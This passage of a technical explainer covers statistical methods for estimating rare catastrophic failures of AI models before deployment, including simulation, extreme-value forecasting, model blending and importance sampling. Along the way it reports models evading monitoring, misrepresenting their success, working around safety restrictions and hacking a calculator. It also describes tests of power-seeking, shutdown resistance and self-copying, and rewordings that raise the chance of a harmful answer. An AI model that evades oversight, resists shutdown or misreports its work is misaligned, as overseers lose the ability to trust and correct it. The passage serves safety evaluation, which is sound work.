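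Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4 to simulate the newer GPT-5.5. The simulator had access to the original session, past tool responses and a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands. It also had read-only access to network services.

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated version of the same final step and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the simulated version passed as real 11.6 percent of the time. With all of it, that rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

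The original session helps less when the new model does something the old one didn't. A catastrophic action would probably be new in this way, so the simulator would have the least information for predicting its consequences. The 49.5 percent figure is an average over ordinary coding work and doesn't measure how realistic the tools would seem to an agent trying to disable its own monitoring.

### What a limit of one in 200,000 leaves open

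OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. That limit roughly fits the sample size, which was 200,000 conversations for each of the older models. A failure with that rate would appear once on average in such a sample, and would have a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all.

At OpenAI's limit of 5 failures per million messages, a billion messages would contain 5,000 failures. If a simulation of 200,000 messages finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 per million, or 15,000 failures in a billion messages. The engineering assistant's target of one in a hundred billion is 500,000 times lower than OpenAI's limit.

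Larger simulations would help, but not nearly enough. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. They suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting for the resulting bias, which is one of several ways to estimate rates too low for ordinary sampling.

### Testing with public conversations

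Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9 percent of the time, only a little better than guessing.

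*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the experiment to five models and 19 categories. The average error was about a factor of three for the three GPT-5-series models in the original comparison, and 95 percent of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate, although its original conversations came from much older models.

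Sheahan and Carroll report that the method's errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, so the two figures probably measure error differently. A poor result on the agent-related categories is still plausible, because about two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

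If a test of 100,000 conversations finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 30 per million, or 30,000 failures in a billion messages. That is twice the bound for 200,000 private conversations, even before allowing for the age of the data.

### Real use may contain no opportunity for catastrophe

Realistic data is very useful for studying common misbehaviour. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 percent of them and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 percent, possibly with some overlap. Two percent is about 170 sessions, which is enough to measure the problem and see whether a new model is better.

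Real use can also reveal rarer problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. The company found no overtly malicious actions, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many completions gave the model a chance to do serious harm.

If one decision in a million is an opportunity for a catastrophic choice, as in the earlier example, and each message involves one decision, a sample of 200,000 messages has an 82 percent chance of containing no opportunities. Even a sample of 1.3 million has a 27 percent chance of containing none, so a model that would take every such opportunity could easily pass the test.

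OpenAI's ChatGPT data probably contains even fewer opportunities for catastrophic choices than real use as a whole, because it excludes business accounts, the coding agent Codex and software that connects to the models directly. Agents with access to company databases or critical systems are more likely to appear in these excluded uses. The coding sessions in the tool experiment fill part of this gap, but they come only from OpenAI employees.

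Past traffic also reflects what older models could do. People don't ask a model to run a power station if it can't, so old conversations contain no opportunity to sabotage one. People may give a better model that job, along with permissions no earlier model had. A catastrophe might also take many steps, whereas the ChatGPT simulation produces only the next response. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts in early experiments, but those forecasts concerned misbehaviour that can occur in a single response.

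Testers can add the missing opportunities for harm themselves, for example by putting the password to an important database into an otherwise real coding session. This makes the dangerous situation common enough to study, but testers then have to estimate separately how often it will arise in deployment. The password may also look out of place, and a model that treats it as a likely test may behave differently than it would with a real one.

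## Forecasting a larger deployment from the riskiest test queries

A failure-free record gives every passed test the same weight, even though the model may have passed some with near certainty and others only by luck. Even when the model never fails, testers can learn from measuring how close it came to failing on each query. Jones and colleagues use the riskiest test queries to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a deployment up to about a thousand times larger than the test set.

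### From near misses to a forecast

The method starts from the elicitation probability of each test query, the chance that one sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. Call it p, and note that it belongs to a single query, whereas the failure rate is an average over all queries. The testers turn each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score, and every possible score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100 percent.

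Next, the testers rank the scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of all queries that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds, the second highest is the level that two in 1,000 exceed, and so on. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

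A forecast for n queries needs the score Q that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so −log n = aQ + b. Solving for Q gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper's printed formula has the wrong sign in front of b. Converting the score back to a probability using p = e^(−e^(−Q)) gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If we extend a straight line through them, −log p falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

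| Riskiest query in | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.22% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% | forecast |

The formula gives the same 1.7 percent for 100,000 queries, with a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. With the sign as printed, it would give 99.6 percent.

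The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measurements. The forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7 to 0.3 percent if the one-in-1,000 query were about a third as risky, and rise to 6.4 percent if it were three times as risky.

Many queries less risky than the worst one also add to the total danger. In this example, summing over the whole tail gives an average failure rate of about 1.3 per million queries, and a 12 percent chance of at least one failure in 100,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3,000 per million after 1,000 tests without a failure. The forecast is over 2,000 times lower because the testers measured small probabilities instead of counting failures, and because they assumed that the line continues. The forecast depends heavily on that assumption, since about nine tenths of the predicted failures come from queries riskier than the one-in-1,000 level.

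### Why the scores might follow a line

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem resembles the better-known result that averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest value in a large sample tends towards one of three standard shapes, whatever the original distribution looked like. Roughly, one applies to quantities with a ceiling, one to quantities with enormous extremes, such as personal wealth, and one, the *Gumbel distribution*, to many quantities in between.

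In the Gumbel case, each equal increase in the score makes queries above it rarer by about the same factor. If one query in 1,000 exceeds some score and one in 10,000 exceeds a score 0.4 higher, then about one in 100,000 exceeds a score 0.8 higher than the first. Plotting the logarithm of rarity against the score therefore gives a straight line.

The theory doesn't establish that a particular model's scores belong to the Gumbel case. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try fitting a line, but experiments are needed to show whether the line can be trusted.

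Even the tail of a distribution in the Gumbel family may not follow a straight line. For a bell curve, one value in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and one in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 above. A straight line through these points, drawn on a log scale for rarity, puts the one-in-100,000 level at 4.62, but the correct figure is 4.26. The forecast is too high because the bell curve falls off faster than the line predicts. If a distribution falls off more slowly than the line predicts, the forecast will be too low, and a safety claim based on it will understate the risk.

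*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that evaluating how well they extrapolate is inherently difficult. Testers can check a forecast for 100,000 queries by running that many, but doing so makes the forecast unnecessary.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues' main experiments tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological topics. For each chemical or topic, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries that tried to extract the information. The researchers put these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them. To measure p with little computation, they calculated the probability that the model would answer with one particular harmful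 sentence. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The method was compared with a simpler one, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
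|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Riskiest query, share of forecasts too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on every measure, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten.

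Over a wider range of sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but a minority were very wrong, and a developer with a single forecast can't tell which kind it is.

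The method tends to forecast too high, partly for a mathematical reason. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that its forecasts are too high on average even when the tail is perfectly straight. In the worked example, the correct figure for 100,000 queries is 1.7 percent, but ten-point fits to different random test sets would give about 6 percent on average, measured on the scale of scores. The bias comes from the rule that assigns a rarity to each of the top scores, and a different rule can remove it. The forecasts would still vary randomly, because ten scores are too few to determine a line precisely.

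Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries, one that used little compute and could write many, and one that used more compute but wrote better ones. The forecasts picked the better choice 63 percent of the time, and 79 percent of the time when the two differed by more than a factor of 100. This is a sensible use for a rough forecast, since a mistake wastes only some computing time.

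### Power-seeking and other misaligned choices

Later experiments in the paper test choices that are closer to catastrophic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine. A system prompt is the standing instructions that tell a model what job it is doing. The same model then received these prompts along with questions that offered two actions, one of them misaligned. Of the 107 questions, 41 tested whether it would seek power, 33 whether it would resist being shut down, and 33 whether it would copy itself or important information elsewhere. One question asked whether it would resist a temporary shutdown that some changes required.

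Here p was the probability of picking the misaligned action, and each "query" was a different system prompt. The forecasts for the worst prompt were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline, and about 24 percent of the forecasts were too low. When no prompt in the test set had pushed the model above 50 percent, the case a developer would care about, the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline. The advantage over the baseline disappeared when the researchers averaged the probability over groups of ten questions.

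An error of 5 points is small for a behaviour that some prompts produce half the time, but far too large for the engineering assistant, which has a target of one failure in a hundred billion projects. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations. Picking option A takes a single token (a word or word fragment), whereas an agent would have to take many steps to copy itself.

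### One fixed sentence or any harmful answer

The probability of one exact sentence is easy to calculate, but a model can give the same dangerous information in thousands of other ways. To check whether this mattered, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about three when the riskiest test query was used as the forecast.

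This is encouraging, but 500 samples can't measure a probability much below one in 500. Angell and colleagues estimate smaller probabilities with importance sampling, which draws answers from a model altered to fail more often and corrects for the alteration. They estimated the risk of 7,725 reworded versions of harmful requests, used 30 percent of them to predict the highest risk among the other 70 percent, and found a close match. But the predicted set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both sets.

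Their data also show how much the risk can depend on a request's wording. Microsoft's model Phi-4 had an estimated harm probability of five in a trillion for one request, but 1.5 in 1,000 for one of 25 ordinary rewordings of it. A tester who tried only the original wording would have concluded that the request was practically safe.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) considers tests that sample every query k times and count the failures. The counts determine only k facts about how risk is spread over queries: the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^k. With one sample per query, testers learn only the average of p, so they can't distinguish the trigger version of the engineering assistant from the dice version. Adding more queries makes the estimates of these k averages more precise but doesn't reveal any others.

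Any forecast beyond k attempts per query therefore assumes a shape for the distribution of p, the probability of success on one attempt. For example, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses between one and 100 attempts per problem to predict the results of up to 1,000. The shape matters most where p is close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that success over many attempts follows a power law, which is easy to extrapolate, if and only if the distribution of p also follows a power law near zero. A few samples per problem provide very little information about the distribution there.

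### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach keeps the query fixed and changes the model. Developers often have a version of the model with less safety training, which fails far more often. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend the two versions, measure how often the blends fail, and extrapolate to the safe model's failure rate, a method they call *Logit Path Extrapolation*.

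At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a number called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The method runs both models on the same text and mixes their logits:

mixed logit = α × (safe model's logit) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's logit).

It then picks a token using the mixed logits, adds it to the text and repeats. Setting α = 1 gives the safe model, α = 0 gives the less safe one, and values in between give models of intermediate safety.

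Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in α when the rate is well below 100 percent. Suppose a blend with α = 0.4 complies with a harmful request 30 percent of the time, and one with α = 0.6 complies 3 percent of the time. Each increase of 0.2 divides the rate by ten, so the forecast for the safe model (α = 1) is 0.03 percent. A few hundred samples from the blends are enough for a rough estimate, whereas the safe model would take about 10,000 samples to produce three failures.

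The method starts near the safe model and moves towards the less safe one in steps of 0.05, drawing ten samples at each step, until the blend complies at least half the time. It then moves back, drawing up to 100 samples at each step, until a blend complies in none of them. It fits the line to the failure rates from this second pass.

Pernice and Aranguri tried this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version modified to remove the internal direction that produces refusals. They took harmful requests that the original model had refused all 100 times and tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method separated these requests from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples. This test only measured how well the method sorts requests, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate.

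Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested the rates directly in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They compared a model before and after training to write secure code, and extended the path between the two versions past the earlier one until insecure code became common. Their method needs failure labels at only one point on the path. It finds the slope of the line from how quickly each failing output at that point becomes more probable as the blend changes. With 1,024 labelled outputs per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000 outputs.

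This is much better accuracy than Jones and colleagues achieved, but the question was easier because the prompts were fixed and the outputs were short pieces of code. Reichherzer and colleagues explain why the line isn't guaranteed to hold. Changing α shifts the log-odds between any two next tokens linearly, but a failure can consist of many tokens and take many forms, and the total probability of those forms needn't follow a line. They checked the line only at rates that direct counting can confirm, which are about a million times higher than the engineering assistant's target.

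### Causes of failure that the sample doesn't contain

Both kinds of extrapolation assume that the rare failures are more extreme cases of something testers can measure, and that the trend already visible in the sample's tail continues smoothly. Jones and colleagues compare their method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from readings near the surface. The prediction works if the water gets steadily colder with depth, but it could miss a hot spring at the bottom.

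In the worked example, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries was 1.7 percent. Suppose that the model also always fails on an unrelated kind of query that makes up one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of containing none of these. The ten highest scores and the forecast are then the same as before, and even a perfect fit to those scores would not reveal these failures. But 100,000 real queries have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such query, and the true failure rate is about 11 per million instead of 1.3.

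Schwarzer and Niekum give the general formula. If a fraction ε of queries belongs to a separate kind, the chance that m tests miss it and N later queries include it is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

This has the same form as the earlier formula for a system that passes its tests and then fails in use, with the frequency of the hidden kind of query in place of the failure rate, so the worst case is the same. With 100 real queries for every test, a kind that makes up about one query in 20,000 has a 95 percent chance of being absent from 1,000 tests and then appearing in use.

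Logit Path Extrapolation can miss one of the ways a model fails even when every test uses the right query. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post imagines a model that calls users "numbskull" once in a million conversations and "buffoon" once in 100,000. The less safe version says "numbskull" very often but never says "buffoon". A line fitted to blends of the two versions would predict one insult in a million conversations, but the true rate is 11 times higher.

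Something similar may have happened in one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests. The failures they sampled from the altered model matched only 12 percent of the real model's failures, and the estimate was eight times too low. In two other tests none of the failures matched, yet the estimates were within about 30 percent of the direct counts. Missing forms of failure don't always make the estimate inaccurate, but a developer who has never seen the real model fail can't check whether any are missing.

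Forecasts have also been too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method of Jones and colleagues to public chat messages marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability, on any prompt, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts did worst, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, with no clear trend by model size. Each forecast used only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, so the conditions were unusually hard for the method. The errors could come from a kind of prompt missing from the sample, or from a tail that bends away from the method's extrapolation.

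If the line predicts that some query in the deployment will have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the assessor still has a strong reason not to release the model. A low forecast is weaker evidence of safety, because it covers only the causes that show up in the sample. For any other cause, the assessor has only the rule of three.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In one experiment, they instructed a small model to keep a password secret and trained it to reduce the forecast's error. A safeguard blocked any adjustment aimed at raising a prompt's risk score. The training cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and made the worst leak far less likely. Without the safeguard, the forecast still improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The training also needs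 examples of the rare, dangerous prompts, so it can't prepare the model for a cause of failure that nobody has thought of.

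## Sampling from a model made to fail more often

To forecast from the riskiest test queries, a tester needs the elicitation probability of each query, and small probabilities are slow to measure by counting failures. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, the tester needs about 100 million samples to see a hundred harmful answers. With *importance sampling*, which Angell and colleagues used, the tester can get a similar estimate from far fewer samples, drawn from a *proposal model*, an altered copy of the model that fails more often.

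### Correcting for the alteration

Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives the output y to a fixed prompt, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal model does. Let h(y) be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability p is the total probability of all harmful outputs:

p = Σ P(y) h(y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y).

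The right-hand side is an average over outputs from the proposal model, in which each harmful output counts as its *weight*, P(y)/Q(y), and each harmless one counts as zero. To estimate this average, the tester draws n outputs from the proposal model, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by n. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it averages exactly p over many repetitions, as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful output that the original can. The weights are easy to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to each token it writes.

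Suppose only one output is harmful, and the original model gives it once in a million tries and the proposal model once in ten. Its weight is then 0.00001. A thousand samples from the proposal model would contain it about a hundred times and give an estimate of about one in a million, with a typical error of 9.5 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 111 million samples to be as accurate.

The ideal proposal model would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the original does. Its probabilities would be

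Q(y) = P(y) h(y)/p.

Every weight would then equal p, and a single sample would give the exact answer. But the formula contains p, the number the tester is trying to find. Generating such an output token by token doesn't avoid this problem, because each step requires the probability that the text so far will end in harm, and before the first token that probability is p. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that even GPT-2 Small, a very small language model, can write about 10^47 different sequences of ten tokens, far too many to add up.

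A practical proposal model has to fail often without changing the mix of failures too much. Yang and colleagues express this as a formula for the estimate's variance relative to p²:

[(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]/n.

Here r is the share of the proposal model's outputs that are harmful, and χ² (chi-square) measures how much its mix of harmful outputs differs from the original's. If half the proposal model's outputs are harmful and their mix matches the original's, 1,000 samples give a typical error of 3 percent. If instead the original's harmful outputs are half insults and half threats, while the proposal model's are 99 percent insults and 1 percent threats, χ² is about 24 and the typical error rises to 22 percent. The tester would then need about 50 times as many samples to bring the error back to 3 percent.

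### Effective sample size

If a few samples have much larger weights than the rest, they dominate the estimate. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights).

When all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of samples. If 99 samples have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four.

Long outputs make the problem much worse, because an output's weight is the product of one ratio for every token the model writes. Suppose the logarithm of this ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the two models typically differ by about 10 percent in the probability they give a token. Over L tokens, the logarithm of the weight roughly follows a bell curve with variance v = 0.01L. The average squared weight is then e^v times the square of the average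 weight, so the effective share of the samples is e^(−v).

| Tokens in the output | Effective share of samples | Samples needed to be worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 100 | 37% | 272 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 2.2 million |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^-42 % | 3 × 10^45 |

At 1,000 tokens the effective share is e^(−10), so a million samples count as about 45. Keeping the share at 37 percent would require the two models to differ by only about 3 percent per token, which tightly limits how common failures can be made.

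Effective sample size can be too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of samples needed is roughly e^D, where D is the average log weight over outputs from the original model. For 1,000 tokens, D is 5, which gives about 150 samples instead of the 22,000 calculated from the variance. The theorem isn't precise here, and the true requirement could easily be 20 times higher. For 10,000 tokens, e^D is about 5 × 10^21, so even this formula doesn't help with an agent that writes that much.

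These figures describe the weights of all outputs. For a rare failure, only differences among the weights of failing outputs reduce the effective sample size, because any factor they all share cancels out. Testers can also limit how many tokens the alteration affects. In one of Angell and colleagues' designs, the altered model writes the beginning of an answer and the original finishes it, so every token after the switch has a ratio of exactly 1. Long prompts are not a problem either, because only the tokens that the model writes contribute to the weight.

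### Harmful answers that appear once in thousands of samples

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. They first generated one answer per request by choosing the most probable token at every step. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples |
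|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo 3 answered one of the 313 requests harmfully when it tried each once, and 56 of them at least once in 10,000 tries. More samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 did at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

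The right-hand column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make 63 percent of perfectly safe requests look unsafe. Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, rightly or wrongly.

Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity while it writes. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also makes the importance weights more uneven. They compared many settings on a tenth of the requests, chose the one with the lowest estimated variance, and used it for every request.

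With this method, 500 to 1,000 samples gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, which the team tested on two of the models with 20 leading questions for each behavior. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

The comparison can't show how accurate the method is for much rarer failures. If the true probability is one in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful answer on average, which is a poor check on an estimate. The team also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, where a tester most needs the method. The team's estimate of five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request could be correct, but it would take about 200 billion ordinary samples to see one harmful answer.

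The results on rewording have better support. For each request, the team picked the one of 25 rewordings with the highest estimated risk. Picking the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to favor overestimates, so the team checked the results with 100 ordinary samples per request, on a subset of 100 requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests and 61 percent of the reworded ones. The figures were 5 and 31 percent for Phi-4, and 17 and 64 percent for Qwen 2.5.

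An estimated risk of zero means only that none of the sampled answers was harmful. Qwen 2.5's estimated risk was zero for a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 14 percent for one rewording of that request.

The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have for commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. They give formulas for extending the method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but the weight then includes a ratio for every reasoning token, and there can easily be thousands of them.

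### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested a different method on 319 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. Most of the events were simple, such as a model using the word "Sorceress" somewhere in a story. This event is not catastrophic, but its probability is unusually easy to measure.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token at every step, so the researchers could estimate the chance of a rare token without waiting for it to appear. They added up its probability at each step until its first appearance, and averaged the total over about a million ordinary outputs. For the rarest event on the larger model, with a probability of 1.08 in a billion, this gave a standard error of 1.3 percent. Counting appearances would take about 100 billion outputs to reach a standard error of 10 percent.

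The method under test, *Iterative Unalignment*, had to make its estimates without this shortcut. It repeatedly adjusts the parameters of a copy of the model, rewarding changes that make the event more likely and penalizing changes that move the copy away from the original. The penalty grows when the effective sample size falls too low. The finished copy is then used as the proposal model.

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with about 2.6 billion. Outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long. For single-token events with probabilities from 10^-7 to 10^-9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computing used to train the copy. For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, a typical estimate took 37 minutes of computing instead of 25 days. Estimates only had to be within a factor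 of ten of the true value 95 percent of the time, but that is accurate enough to show whether a model is anywhere near a target such as one in a hundred billion.

Training the copy takes too much computing for the method to be a good choice for common events. In tests where three words had to appear in order, the method used about 60 times as much computing as ordinary sampling for an event with a probability of 0.26 percent. The two methods needed the same amount at a probability of around one in 30,000, and at about one in 800,000 the method was 35 times as efficient. When the words could appear in any order, it was at most 11 times as efficient. That task is harder because the copy has to keep all the possible orders in roughly the right proportions.

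Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and their outputs short, because checking hundreds of estimates takes a lot of computing. The gains were generally smaller on Gemma 2 than on GPT-2, and the researchers suggest that the weights may be harder to control for larger models and more complex events. They also had no realistic failures with known probabilities to test the method on, so its accuracy for a failure such as deleting a database is not yet known.

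A realistic failure would also make it harder to choose the reward. For a single token, the reward can be the token's own probability. For an agent that obtains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, which is a necessary step. That seems sensible if the agent can destroy the data with only one command, but if it could also overwrite the data, the copy might learn to delete and almost never overwrite. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained a copy to produce the word "connect" and used it to estimate the probability of that word or certain others. The errors grew as they added alternatives.

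They also found that a common measure of accuracy, the average squared error relative to the true value, can favour a method that misses failures. An estimate that is too low is wrong by at most 100 percent, while one that is ten times too high is wrong by 900 percent. In one comparison, the event with the worst estimates, most of them too low, had the largest apparent improvement over ordinary sampling by this measure. So they measured errors in factors of ten instead, and counted an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

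Both methods estimate the risk of one prompt at a time, so they would suit the dice version of the engineering assistant but not the trigger version. Finding a trigger requires searching over inputs, and Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton have also applied importance sampling to that search.

### When the proposal model misses a way of failing

Suppose a model can fail in two ways. Failure A has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and failure B a probability of 10 in 100,000, so the total is 11 in 100,000. The proposal model produces A half the time, but B only once in 100 million samples.

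A thousand samples from the proposal model contain about 500 instances of A, each with a weight of 10^-5/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimate is therefore 500 × 0.00002/1,000, which is 10^-5. The standard error calculated from the samples is 3 percent of the estimate. The tester would report an apparently precise failure probability of one in 100,000, when the true figure is eleven times higher.

The estimate is still unbiased. B has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing among the thousand samples, and its weight would be 10^-4/10^-8, or 10,000. The estimate would then be about 10, which is impossible for a probability. Averaged over all possible runs, these overestimates exactly offset the underestimates from runs that miss B. But a tester who does one run will almost certainly get the answer that is eleven times too low. The true standard error, which accounts for the runs in which B appears, is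 100,000 times larger than the one the tester would calculate.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) analyses this problem in general. With too few samples from a badly chosen distribution, either the sample contains no failures or the estimate settles on the probability of a smaller event contained in the one of interest. In this example, the smaller event is A. Something similar may explain why one of Reichherzer and colleagues' estimates was eight times too low.

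Several standard checks would not help the tester here.

| Check | Result in this example | Would it reveal B? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error from the samples | 3% | No |
| Repeating the run with new samples | Estimates agree within a few percent | No |
| Effective sample size among the failures | 100%, since every A has the same weight | No |
| Largest weight as a share of the total | 0.2% | No |
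| Average weight of all outputs, which should be 1 | 0.9999, give or take 0.03 | No |
| 30,000 samples from the original model | About three instances of B | Yes, 95% of the time |
| Another proposal model that often produces B | An estimate ten times higher | Yes |
| A known instance of B, scored by both models | A weight of about 10,000 | Yes |

The first five checks use only samples from the same proposal model, and those samples almost never include B. The checks can reveal a bad estimate, for example when one sample has most of the total weight, but they can't confirm that an estimate is good. Yang and colleagues also warn that effective sample size can stay high while the proposal model misses an important kind of failure.

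Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a stronger result about the standard error. A tester who stops when it falls below a chosen tolerance will probably stop by some number of samples that depends only on the tolerance, however many samples the problem requires. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, which works well in several of their examples, but they also describe a case where it fails. For example, one of a million possible outputs might account for half of the original model's probability, with the others sharing the rest equally, while the proposal model picks among all million equally. A thousand samples would have a 99.9 percent chance of missing the important output, and if they missed it, their weights would all be identical.

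The average weight fails for another reason. It should be 1 because the original model's probabilities add up to 1, and missing B lowers it by only 0.01 percent. Random variation in a thousand samples is about 300 times larger.

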